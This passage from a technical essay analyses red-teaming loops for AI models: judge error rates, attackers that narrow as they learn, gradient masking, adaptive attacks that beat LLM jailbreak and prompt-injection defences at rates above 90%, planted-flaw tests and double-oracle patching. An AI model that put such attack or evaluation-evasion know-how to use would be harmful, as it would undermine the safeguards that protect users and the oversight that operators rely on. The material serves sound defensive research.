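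If the judge misses a real violation, the loop doesn't add the corresponding constraint, just as if a weaker attacker had failed to find the violation. Suppose each run has a probability p = 0.1 of a successful attack, and the judge misses 24% of successful attacks at random. The chance of a recorded success per run falls to 0.076, and the chance that 30 runs all come back clean despite the violation rises from 4% to 9%.

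A false alarm, in which the judge flags an acceptable response, adds a constraint that isn't in the requirement, so the cut may remove compliant models. In the threshold filter, the feasible thresholds run from 30 up to 32. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a harmless message that scores 20. Blocking it requires a threshold below 20, but letting through the harmless message that scores 30 requires a threshold of at least 30. This one false alarm empties the feasible set, and a developer who trusts the judge will conclude that no threshold works. If she had collected no constraints from harmless messages, she would not notice a contradiction and would lower the threshold below 20, blocking many harmless messages. This problem is covered in the section on patching.

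The round bound still guarantees that the loop ends here, but it applies to the judge's version of the requirement, so the loop may end by rejecting every good model. The mistake bound from the last section no longer holds, because it requires some model to agree with every label.

A learner can tolerate occasional random errors if it doesn't treat each label as a strict constraint. Montasser and colleagues studied linear classifiers whose training labels are flipped independently with some probability η below one half. Their algorithm minimizes an average loss, so a few wrong labels don't rule out a good classifier. It efficiently finds a classifier whose robust error, measured against the noisy labels, is at most η plus any small amount the user chooses, if the user accepts robustness to slightly smaller changes than the best classifier resists. The proof requires the flips to be independent,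 but the errors of real judges tend to cluster.

### How often judges are wrong

To check their judge, Timm and colleagues had five members of their red-teaming staff label 600 responses. The judge used a language model to score each response for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and flagged it only if all three scores were high enough. It flagged 8 of the 354 responses that were not jailbreaks, a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, and missed 58 of the 246 that were, a miss rate of 23.6%. Requiring three high scores helps explain the higher miss rate, since a real jailbreak that falls short on any one of them goes unflagged.

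These rates probably make the judge look slightly better than it is. The team re-examined only the 84 responses on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, and changed 18 of the labels, which lowered the miss rate from 28.5%. Reviewing only disagreements can only increase agreement, and it could not correct errors that the judge shared with the first labeller. The miss rate also depends on the mix of responses. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the sample contained about as many flagged responses as unflagged ones by design, and 58 of the 206 unflagged ones were real jailbreaks. In a test with a smaller proportion of flagged responses, the judge would miss a larger share of the real jailbreaks.

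Taken at face value, the two rates determine what a given attack success rate (here the share of responses that are real jailbreaks) looks like after judging:

$$\text{measured rate}=0.764\times\text{true rate}+0.023\times(1-\text{true rate}).$$

| True success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 3.0% |
| 9% | 9.0% |
| 20% | 17.1% |
| 60% | 46.8% |

The judge overestimates true rates below about 9% and underestimates those above it. If a patch lowers the true rate from 20% to 1%, the measured rate falls from 17.1% to 3.0%, so a twentyfold improvement looks less than sixfold. If the developer continues until the measured rate is zero, the last rounds will consist mostly of patches against false alarms. The 100 labelled responses from GPT-5.5 illustrate this on a small scale, since the judge flagged two and both were false alarms.

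Misses matter more when a result depends on passing a high threshold. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if the judge flags 75% of requests, and with these average rates it has to succeed on about 98% of them to reach that. In biology the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so even an attack that worked every time would on average score only 67%. Timm and colleagues found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5. The judge's misses can't fully explain this, because the expert's combinations produced ten for the older Grok 4.3, so the miss rate must vary between attacks. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence in biology than for cyberattacks, where the judge missed only 11%. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have produced more jailbreaks than the judge recorded.

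False alarms are easier to correct than misses, because a person can check each flagged response before the developer patches anything. Finding misses requires checking the unflagged responses, which are usually far more numerous.

### Attacks that exploit the judge

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a comparison of six automated judges with human labels, reports the false-alarm rate separately because false alarms inflate the measured success rate. The inflation is worst when an attack counts as successful if the judge flags any one of many responses. Suppose a model gives 100 harmless responses to variations of one request. If the judge's false-alarm rate is 2.3% and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one response is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

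*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes this effect in an audit with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after each attack's rate was multiplied by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful. This correction removes false alarms but does not add missed attacks.

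The audit found that four widely used judges did little better than chance on a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses. Timm and colleagues measured 89% agreement between judge and people, but on a different sample. The audit asked people to label only responses that a first automated judge had already flagged, which leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. Its results therefore describe hard cases, and cannot show how many harmful responses the first judge missed. A find-and-patch loop collects these hard cases, because an attacker that searches for flagged responses will find the judge's errors as well as the model's.

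Adding more judges did not solve the problem. On some kinds of request, the judges in the audit agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. When all the other judges had misjudged a response, the remaining one was usually wrong too. Requiring several flagged responses to the same request before counting a success worked better, since they are less likely to all be false alarms.

A judge's misses do further damage if the judge also trains the model. Developers often train chat models by reinforcement learning against a reward model, a network that scores responses. If the reward model gives a harmful response a high score, training makes that response more likely. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for such failures directly. An attacker model writes a prompt with a harmful and a safe response. *ARES* then tests whether the reward model scores the harmful response too highly and,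 separately, whether the defended model responds harmfully to the prompt.

Liang and colleagues retrain the reward model on the cases it got wrong before they retrain the defended model. If they retrained the defended model first, the flawed scores would reinforce the behaviour that the patch is supposed to remove. They report substantially better safety on several benchmarks for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but another language model judged the responses, so the size of the reported improvement also depends on that judge's errors.

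## Finding out whether the attacker has blind spots

Extra runs make up for random misses only if each run has some chance of finding the violation. An attacker that never searches the part of the attack set where the violation lies will report "none found" whether or not the violation exists, so its clean runs are no evidence. A developer who was 90% sure of a violation before 30 million such runs should still be 90% sure after them.

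Such an attacker is biased and, unlike a weak one, does not improve with a bigger budget.

### A loop that covers part of the attack set

Let C be the part of U that the attacker searches, and suppose the attacker is perfect within C. The loop then behaves as if the requirement covered only C. The bound on the number of rounds still holds, every cut is valid, and the final model violates the requirement by at most τ on any input in C. The loop stops normally, and no one can tell from its records that C is smaller than U.

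The loop limits only the violations inside C, but the worst violation over U may lie outside it. To limit violations outside C, the developer has to know how inputs there relate to inputs within it. Suppose every input in U lies within a distance d of some input in C, and f changes by at most H per unit of distance. Then V ≤ τ + Hd, by the same reasoning as for an attacker that checks a grid. This bound is little help with text, because H could be enormous even with a sensible measure of distance between prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that small changes in wording can cause large and unpredictable changes in a model's behaviour.

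Patches can also make a system worse in areas the attacker doesn't search. Suppose a safety filter has a fixed capacity, and θ is the share devoted to English, with the rest left for other languages. To catch harmful messages, the filter needs a share of at least 0.4 for English and at least 0.5 for the other languages, so any θ from 0.4 to 0.5 works. It starts at θ = 0.3, which is 0.1 too low for English but leaves enough for the other languages. The attacker writes only in English, so when the developer raises θ to 0.7, the attacker finds nothing more. But the other languages now have a share of only 0.3, which is 0.2 too low, so the worst violation has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2.

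The developer had no reason to prefer 0.45 to 0.7, because both settings defeat this attacker. The loop selects patches only by whether they defeat the attacker, so a patch that moves a failure out of C passes as well as one that removes it. A later section describes how this happened with Go-playing programs.

### Image classifiers that resisted only the training attack

Adversarial training with projected gradient descent is slow because each attack takes many steps. The fast gradient sign method computes the slope of the loss once, then moves every pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) made training on these one-step attacks work, but they also described a common failure, which they called catastrophic overfitting. When it happens, accuracy under a multi-step attack suddenly drops to 0%, even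 on the training images.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows one such failure on CIFAR10, with changes to each pixel limited to 8/255. Around the thirteenth pass through the data, accuracy under the single-step attack used in training jumps, while accuracy under a ten-step attack collapses. A developer who tracked only the training attack would think the network had improved.

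The single-step attack relies on the loss continuing to rise in the direction it first rises. Suppose an attacker can move an input anywhere from −1 to 1, starting at 0, and the loss initially rises to the right. The single-step attack jumps straight to 1. If the loss peaks at 0.5 and is low at 1, this attack fails, but an attacker taking steps of 0.1 reaches the peak. Training on single-step attacks lowers the loss at 1 and may leave the peak untouched. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to this effect, known as gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradient is no longer a useful guide to them.

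Starting the single step from a random point seemed to help, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that it does not prevent the collapse. They had more success with an extra training term that keeps the gradient pointing in similar directions throughout the allowed region, so that a single step comes closer to the strongest attack. As a simpler safeguard, Wong and colleagues also measured accuracy under a multi-step attack on a small batch during training and stopped when it fell.

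Gradient masking also misled researchers who were not using single-step training. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that were supposed to resist attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and attacks designed for the type of masking could get around such defences.

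One sign of masking is that an attacker who can only query the network succeeds where an attacker who can read its weights fails, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains. The attacker with the weights can do everything the other can, so its failure suggests a flaw in its attack. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that the checklist of five signs that researchers came to treat as a sufficient test for masking does not cover every case, so a defence can pass even though its apparent robustness comes from masking.

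### Language-model defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in 12 defences for language models. In the original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero, but those evaluations used fixed lists of known attacks or automated attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers, which change their approach to suit the defence. These attackers used gradient-based optimization, reinforcement learning, search or human red-teamers, and their success rate was above 90% against most of the defences.

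Three of the 12 defences worked by training the model on attacks, so they are the closest to a find-and-patch loop. Each rate in the table is the share of test cases on which the attacker succeeded.

| Defence | Threat | Adaptive attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
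| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection against agents | Search | 96% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on the fixed attacks of the same benchmark. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand to make sure the attackers had not just exploited scoring errors.

In their tests on GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attacks never succeeded, either with no defence or with any of seven defences added, so these attacks could not show whether a defence helped. The search attacker succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence and in 47% to 81% with one of the defences.

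Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The competition and the search attacker had 29 scenarios in common, each a combination of task, model and defence. In each of these scenarios, at least one participant succeeded, while the search attacker succeeded in 69% of them.

These models date from 2025, but newer defences have done no better. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for agents that operate websites. The attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds of feedback from it. Averaged over the defences, it made agents that see only screenshots complete the harmful action in 91.87% of cases, and agents that also read the page's code in 91.99%.

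Nasr and colleagues compare the three trained defences to earlier work on images, where training on fixed or weak attacks also failed. They say training gave meaningful robustness only when it searched for new attacks inside the loop, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. That is a reason to keep searching for new attacks throughout the loop, but an attacker that learns during the loop may search less and less of U.

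### Attackers that narrow as they learn

Reinforcement learning rewards an attacker model for each success, so the model tends to repeat what has worked. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, measured this tendency in attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. Their diversity score compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and is 0 when all the attacks are the same. Their success rate is the share of attempts that an automated judge counted as successful.

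| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no attack training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Also rewarded for differing from earlier batches | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Given varied goals and rewarded for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The attacker in the last row received a specific goal and made several successive attempts. It got a higher reward when an attempt both succeeded and differed from its previous ones. Beutel and colleagues removed the part of each embedding that represented the goal, so that attempts were compared by tactic instead of topic. The method restored some of the lost diversity but lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points, though results varied a lot between training runs.

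Success rates alone can hide differences between attackers. When only the best of ten attempts at each goal was counted, the attacker rewarded only for success and the attackers trained over several attempts all succeeded at every goal.

Diversity scores can mislead too. The attacker in the third row had four times the diversity score of the one rewarded only for success, but Beutel and colleagues found its attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye". They also had to penalize length, because an attacker can raise its score by adding irrelevant text. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports a similar problem with several later methods, whose attackers could satisfy a diversity reward by rewording a few strategies. These attackers' estimated coverage of unseen attacks levelled off during training. *PIPETTE* instead keeps a running dictionary of strategies and rewards the attacker for going beyond it.

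*CoFiBreak* (2026) points out that the distance between two embeddings depends partly on what the attacker is asking for, so it rewards variety in strategy and in content that does not depend on the request. Its attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest alternative. But it classifies strategies using a list that is fixed during training, so the search can miss strategies that aren't on the list. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, found that adding a diversity reward sometimes produced a better and more varied attacker, and sometimes made training collapse.

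The attacker's range of strategies also narrows when the defender trains alongside it. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the attacker settled on a few ways of framing requests. Keeping its word choice from becoming too predictable didn't change the dominant strategy, and another method improved diversity only slightly.

They suspect that this narrowness left gaps in the defender. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, training lowered the share of successful prompts from 18.8% to 4.7%. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks, the share fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. On a third test, WildJailbreak, it fell from 85.9% to 21.2%. That is the same fourfold reduction as on HarmBench, so the high final rate may only reflect a harder test. DAN is better evidence of a gap because training cut its rate by less than half.

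*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced the narrowing in three runs with different models. After 12 rounds, the attackers had lost 37% to 39% of the initial variety in their attacks on each request. Their first attempts against the original defender succeeded on 58% to 85% of requests, up from at most 4%. One family of tactics grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end. Part of the loss in variety may come from the attacks getting longer, since longer attacks tend to score as more alike, but attacks of similar length still show a loss of 28% to 32%. In two of the runs, variety rose at first, so an early check would have missed the problem.

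A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause by training one attacker against a fixed defender and another against a defender that was also learning. After 12 updates, the first attacker kept 50% of its initial variety and the second kept 89%. After 24 updates, the figures were 52% and 55%. Updating the defender delayed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it, though the experiment had only one run per condition.

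The attacker's blind spots probably arise because it is rewarded only for success. In all 72 updates that Tava re-examined from the earlier runs, the successful attacks were less varied than the full set of attacks, so reinforcing them pushes the attacker towards a narrower range. A measure of shared three-word phrases showed no comparable decline in variety, so a developer who checked only for repeated wording would have missed the narrowing.

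C can therefore shrink while a find-and-patch loop is running. If the attacker stops using a tactic in round 3, a clean result in round 10 is not evidence that the latest model resists that tactic.

### A loop whose cases became easier

Even an attacker rewarded for novelty can drift towards easier cases. In *PENUMBRA*, Rhodes (2026) ran a self-evolving loop on eleven professional obligations, like a financial adviser's duty not to selectively omit material information. In each round, a generator wrote responses that broke the obligations, automated evaluators tried to catch them using written checklists, and the loop revised the checklists. The evaluators correspond to the defended model.

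Rhodes measured difficulty by how often two evaluators disagreed about a response, since they rarely disagree about an obvious violation. The disagreement rate fell from 13.3% in the first round to 8.1%, 5.2% and 3.8%, then rose to 10.0% in the fifth. Disagreement fell overall for all eleven obligations. Rhodes attributes the decline to the loop rewarding evasion and novelty, neither of which leads towards borderline cases.

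To separate the effect of the patches from the change in the cases, Rhodes also applied the first round's checklists to every round. The share of violations these unchanged checklists caught rose from 86.7% to 93.1%, so the miss rate fell by almost half because the cases had become easier. A developer who compared only the misses in the first and last rounds would have wrongly credited the revised checklists with this drop. The revisions caught only 3.4 percentage points more violations, and they raised the false-alarm rate on acceptable responses from 2.6% to 18.2%.

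Five rounds is a short series, and both evaluators were language models whose verdicts Rhodes did not compare with human ones. But a developer can easily copy the control by running the newest attacks against the original model after each round. If that model resists them better than it resisted the first round's attacks, the attacker has become less effective against it, and the patches have helped less than they seem to have.

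### Checks against other attackers

A developer can look for blind spots by testing with a second attacker and keeping its findings out of the patches. This held-out attacker should use a different method, because another copy of the loop's attacker is likely to have the same gaps. Blind spots show up as a difference in how much a patch lowers each attacker's success rate. Suppose both attackers succeed in 40% of attempts before a patch. If the loop's attacker then succeeds in 2% and the held-out attacker in 38%, the patch has stopped most of the attacks the loop was finding but few of the others. Once the developer patches against the held-out attacker too, it becomes part of the loop and she needs a new one.

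The developer can also hold out goals. Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker on one set of harmful goals and tested it on another. Training raised its average success rate from 34% to 85% on the practised goals, but only from 21% to 29% on the held-out ones. They judged success differently on the two sets, so the success rates are not directly comparable, but the attacker clearly gained much more on the practised goals. On some held-out goals, its success rate peaked early and then fell with further training.

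Comparing people with automated attackers is another way to find gaps. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, there were 29 scenarios, and people succeeded in about nine where the search attacker failed. This may partly reflect effort, since many people worked on each scenario, while the search attacker had a single run of up to 800 queries. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search attacker. Repeating the search from new starting points would help to show whether the search attacker was weak or biased. Success in the nine scenarios would mean it was weak, while continued failure would mean it is probably biased. A developer should also look for scenarios where only the program succeeds, since people may overlook attacks too.

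Two independent teams can check each other by comparing the kinds of attack they found. Suppose one team finds 20 kinds and the other finds 15. If only three are common to both, the first team missed 12 kinds that the second found, even if the first team's last runs found no attacks. If 14 are common to both, the teams may have found nearly everything, or they may have searched the same places. The latter is more likely if they shared tools, training or attacker models. A later section covers how to estimate the number of kinds both teams missed.

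### A test with planted flaws

None of these comparisons shows how many flaws exist in total. In a planted-flaw test, someone outside the red team trains the model to misbehave on certain inputs and keeps the list secret. The red team then attacks as usual, and the developer counts how many of the planted flaws the team found. In this invented example, the developer plants ten flaws of each of four kinds, and the red team also finds 23 natural ones.

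| Kind of flaw | Planted | Planted flaws found | Natural flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in English | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Requests in other languages | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Long conversations | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Instructions hidden in files | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The red team found 27 of the 40 planted flaws, or 67.5%. It also found 23 natural flaws. If it found natural flaws at the same rate as planted ones, there are about 23/0.675 ≈ 34 natural flaws, and it missed about 11.

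Treating each kind separately gives a different answer. The estimated number of natural flaws is 10/1.0 = 10 for English, 9/0.9 = 10 for other languages and 4/0.8 = 5 for long conversations. The estimated total for these three is 25, of which the red team missed two. For files, the estimate is 0/0, which is undefined. The red team found no natural flaws in files, but it also found none of the ten known to be there. The overall estimate of 11 missed flaws hides this gap because it rests on the assumption that the red team searches files as effectively as it searches everything else.

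A second run with three times the budget, on newly planted flaws, can show whether the team is weak or biased with files. If the team now finds some of the file flaws, it was weak. If it finds more flaws in long conversations but still none in files, it is probably biased.

Even a perfect score is limited evidence when there are only a few flaws to find. A red team with a 74% chance of finding each English flaw would still find all ten about 5% of the time. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *SoundnessBench*, for instance, used training to hide its planted errors from ordinary attacks.

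The test also covers only the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant. Suppose the model fails when a user uploads a picture containing text, and neither the developer nor the red team has considered pictures. The table has no row for pictures, and its numbers would be the same whether the model had one such flaw or 500.

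## Patching without losing earlier fixes

The bound on the number of rounds depends on each new candidate satisfying the constraints from every attack found so far. Mutapcic and Boyd ensure this by re-solving the whole problem in each round with all the collected attacks. Nobody can do that for a large neural network, so developers use patches that require less computation, and these may undo earlier fixes. A patch can also stop one attack but miss its close variants, or block legitimate requests.

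### How real patches compare with re-solving

Among methods for neural networks, the one in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks* comes close to re-solving. It replaces the constraints from a small set of attacks with tangents, as described earlier, and among the weights that satisfy them all, it looks for those nearest to the original ones. In tests on handwritten digits and the CIFAR10 photographs, most of the improvement often came within 15 to 20 iterations. One attack per class could be enough to improve robustness, but adding attacks to the ordinary training data required more of them.

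The paper also proves that, if the problem has a solution, a finite set of attacks is enough to make the network fully robust on its training images. The correct label has to win by a fixed margin, and scores change only gradually as pixels change, so fixing one attack also protects a small region around it. Finitely many such regions cover the attack set. But if a digit image has 784 pixels that can each move by 0.1, the margin is 0.00001, and a score changes by at most 1 per unit of pixel change, covering the attack set this way would take more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ attacks.

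Adversarial training takes a gradient step on the current batch of attacks instead of re-solving, then discards that batch. The new weights may still resist attacks from earlier batches, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

A filter or rule blocks a described class of inputs, such as every message that contains a certain phrase, without changing the model. As long as the developer only adds blocking rules and never removes or loosens one, a blocked attack stays blocked. However, each new rule may also block more legitimate requests, and no later rule lets them through again.

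### When a gradient step makes the worst case worse

A gradient step can go wrong even if the attacker is perfect. The trainer wants to lower the worst-case loss, φ(θ), which is the largest value of L(θ, u) over all attacks u in U. What she computes is the slope of the loss on one particular attack. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, relates the two. Suppose that U is closed and bounded and that L changes smoothly with θ. If the parameters move in a direction h, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

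$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{u\in U^*(\theta)} h^{\top}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,u),$$

where U*(θ) contains the attacks that are currently the worst. If there is only one, φ has the same slope as the loss on that attack, and a small enough step against the slope lowers the worst-case loss.

Mądry and colleagues used the theorem to justify adversarial training. They concluded that even if several attacks tie for worst, any one of them gives a direction that lowers φ, as long as the loss on that attack has a nonzero slope. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample. A one-line version appears in Cevher's slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let θ be a single number, let the attack u lie between −1 and 1, and let the loss be θu. The worst-case loss φ is then |θ|, which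 is lowest at θ = 0. There all attacks tie, so a perfect attacker may return u = 1. The loss on this attack has slope 1, so the trainer lowers θ, and the worst-case loss rises however small the step.

The mistake in the original proof is to infer that, because moving along the slope raises φ, moving the opposite way lowers it. This is true of a smooth function, but φ can have a kink where attacks tie, and at a kink both directions may raise φ.

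A step can also raise the worst-case loss even when another step would lower it. Suppose a model has two parameters, and attacks A and B tie for the highest loss. The loss on A has slope (1, 2) and the loss on B has slope (1, −1). If the trainer responds only to A, she might change the parameters by (−0.1, −0.2). The loss on A then falls by 0.5, but the loss on B rises by 0.1, and so does the worst-case loss. If she had instead lowered only the first parameter by 0.1, both losses would have fallen by 0.1.

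*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a method by Latorre and colleagues that finds the better step. It computes several attacks on the same input and looks for the best weighted combination of their slopes. In the example, weights of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B give the combined slope (1, 0), so the step changes only the first parameter.

Exact ties may be rare, but a near tie can cause the same problem because real steps have a finite length. If A had been worse than B by 0.05, the step against A alone would still have raised the worst-case loss by 0.05. Cevher shows that attacks on the same image from different starting points end at clearly separate points with similar, high losses, so near ties seem common.

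It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. On CIFAR10, the method of Latorre and colleagues improved robustness faster in early training and was more stable than ordinary adversarial training. But ordinary adversarial training did better on networks with two standard components, ReLU units and batch normalization (which rescales the values passing between layers). Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain this.

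Inexact attacks cause a separate problem, since the theorem applies only to exact worst-case attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly cover projected gradient descent, although training with that attack does seem to work against the kind of change used in training. According to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), the gradient can be zero at an attack that isn't the worst case, and training then stalls while worse attacks remain.

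Mądry and colleagues partly answered this by arguing that an attack at a local maximum is the worst within some smaller region, so training on it should make progress against an attacker confined to that region. This is reasonable apart from the problem with ties, but training this way against a biased attacker also produces a model that is robust only where that attacker searches.

### Cycles from answering only the latest attack

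Forgetting earlier fixes can keep a find-and-patch loop going forever, even if each patch completely stops the attack it targets. Suppose a developer must choose between two patches. Patch 1 stops only attack A, and patch 2 stops only attack B. She uses patch 1 to stop A, so the attacker switches to B. She then replaces patch 1 with patch 2, and A works again. If this cycle continues, the system is no safer after 100 rounds than after one.

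If she had kept both constraints, she would have known after two attacks that neither patch satisfies both. She could then choose a patch at random for each request. If she chose them with equal probability, each attack would succeed half the time, and no other split would do better against an attacker who knows the split. If she used patch 1 for 60% of requests, attack B would succeed 60% of the time.

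*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that adversarial training can cycle in this way even for a linear classifier. The proof assumes that in each round the attacker finds the exact worst attack and the trainer then finds the best classifier for the attacked data.

The cycle comes from features the attacker can push across the boundary between the classes. Suppose a feature averages +0.1 in the positive class and −0.1 in the negative class, and the attacker can shift it by 0.3. A classifier trained on ordinary data gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker then shifts it down by 0.3 in the positive class and up by 0.3 in the negative class, so the averages become −0.2 and +0.2. Retraining on these attacks makes the weight negative. The attacker then shifts the feature the other way, so the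 averages become +0.4 and −0.4, and retraining makes the weight positive again.

A robust classifier exists that gives this feature zero weight, but the trainer does not find it because in each round she fits the attacks on the previous classifier and ignores how the attacker will respond to the new one. Balcan and colleagues proved that the weights never settle if the data have enough such features and the training penalizes large weights strongly enough. For a linear classifier, the trainer can avoid this because a formula gives the worst attack on any set of weights. She can put that formula into the loss and minimize the worst case directly. Neural networks have no such formula, but in practice their trainers take small steps instead of refitting completely, so the theorem does not show that their training must cycle.

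### Keeping every patch and every attack

McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, published a method in 2003 that avoids these cycles. Their running example was a robot that plans a path while an adversary decides where to place sensors. The method, now called the double oracle method, keeps every move that either side has found. For patches and attacks, it works as follows:

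1. Using only the patches and attacks collected so far, compute the best mix of patches for the developer and the best mix of attacks for the attacker.
2. Search all possible patches for the best one against the attacker's mix, and all possible attacks for the best one against the developer's mix.
3. If neither search improves on the current result, stop. Otherwise add what they found and return to step 1.

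Adding a third possible patch to the example shows how this differs from patching against the latest attack. The table shows how often each attack succeeds.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Patch 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Patch 3 | 20% | 40% |

A developer who answers only the latest attack never chooses patch 3, because patch 1 is better against A and patch 2 is better against B. The double oracle method finds patch 3. It starts with patch 1 and attack A, then the attacker adds B and the developer adds patch 2. Each side's best strategy is now to use its two options equally often, and attacks succeed 50% of the time. Against an even mix of A and B, patch 3 would let through only 30%, so the developer adds it. Her best mix is then patch 3 for five-sixths of requests and patch 2 for the rest, which limits each attack to a one-in-three success rate. The method stops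 there because neither side can do better by adding another patch or attack.

If the numbers of possible patches and attacks are finite, the method must stop, because every round before the last adds at least one new move. When it stops, each side has searched all its options and found no better reply, so both mixes are optimal for the whole game. As with the other bounds, a finite number of rounds can still be too large to be practical for a network with billions of parameters.

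If the attacker's success rate can fall short of the best possible by up to e, the guarantee weakens by e. When the attacker finds nothing that succeeds more than a third of the time, the best attack succeeds at most 1/3 + e of the time, or about 38% for e = 0.05. No useful value of e is known for a biased attacker. If the search for patches is imperfect, the developer may miss a better mix, but the limit on attacks against the mix she has still holds.

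To find the best patch for a neural network against an attacker's mix of old attacks, the developer trains the network on those attacks, weighting each by how often it appears in the mix. An attack that every available patch stops gets no weight, while one that only some patches stop may get a lot.

### Guarantees for an average of many models

In the double oracle method, both sides remember past rounds, but for some problems only one side needs to. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan compare two methods by which side remembers. In Mutapcic and Boyd's loop, the developer accounts for all past attacks and the attacker responds only to the current candidate, so the developer's problem grows with each stored attack. In the averaging method mentioned earlier, from Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues' *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (2014), the attacker accounts for all past candidates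 and the developer responds only to the current attack, so the developer's problem does not grow.

The proof relies on the attacker's regret. Regret compares the attacks it actually used with the single attack that would have done best if used in every round. The argument has three steps:

1. Each candidate violates its constraint by at most ε on the attack it was built to answer, so the average violation over all rounds is at most ε.
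2. The attacker improves its attack by gradient steps, which keep the average regret below ε if there are enough rounds. No single attack can therefore average more than 2ε against the candidates.
3. If the constraints are convex in the parameters, averaging the parameters of all the candidates gives a model with a violation of at most 2ε on every attack.

The number of rounds needed is G²D²/ε², where D is the width of the attack set and G bounds how fast the violation changes as the attack changes. If GD = 1 and ε = 0.05, 400 rounds guarantee a violation of at most 0.1.

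The last candidate has no such guarantee. In the game with patches 1 and 2, the last model is always one of the two patches, and one of the attacks always succeeds against it. Only the third step needs convexity in the parameters. Without convexity, the developer can choose one of the past models at random for each request, and no fixed attack will have an expected violation above 2ε. This still requires the other assumptions, including that she can answer each attack to within ε and that the attacker's gradient steps don't get stuck at a poor local maximum.

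Ben-Tal and colleagues also give a version for attackers that make errors. The attack set need not be convex, but the violation must be linear in the attack. In each round, the attacker searches for the attack that would have done best against all past candidates together, with some random noise added. If each search comes within ε of the best, the final violation is at most 4ε with high probability: ε from the developer's approximate solutions, 2ε from the attacker's errors and ε from the remaining regret. As in the earlier guarantee, an imperfect attacker weakens the result by a known amount, but here that amount is twice the attacker's error.

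Deploying a mix would mean keeping several models and sending each request to one of them at random. If the attacker can retry, this gives much less protection than the average success rate per attempt implies. When each attempt succeeds half the time, at least one of five attempts succeeds with probability 97%. Assigning each user to one model stops them from reaching a different model by retrying, but an attacker can open several accounts or find out by trial which model is answering. A mix is most useful when a single failure does little damage, or when failed attempts get the attacker caught. If an attack must never succeed, mixing two models that each fail this requirement doesn't help.

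If the patches are filters, the developer can run all of them on every request. With patches 1 and 2 both active, neither attack succeeds. The original game did not include this option, but in practice it is often the first one to try. The drawback is that the system blocks a legitimate request whenever any one of the filters does.

### When old attacks can be dropped

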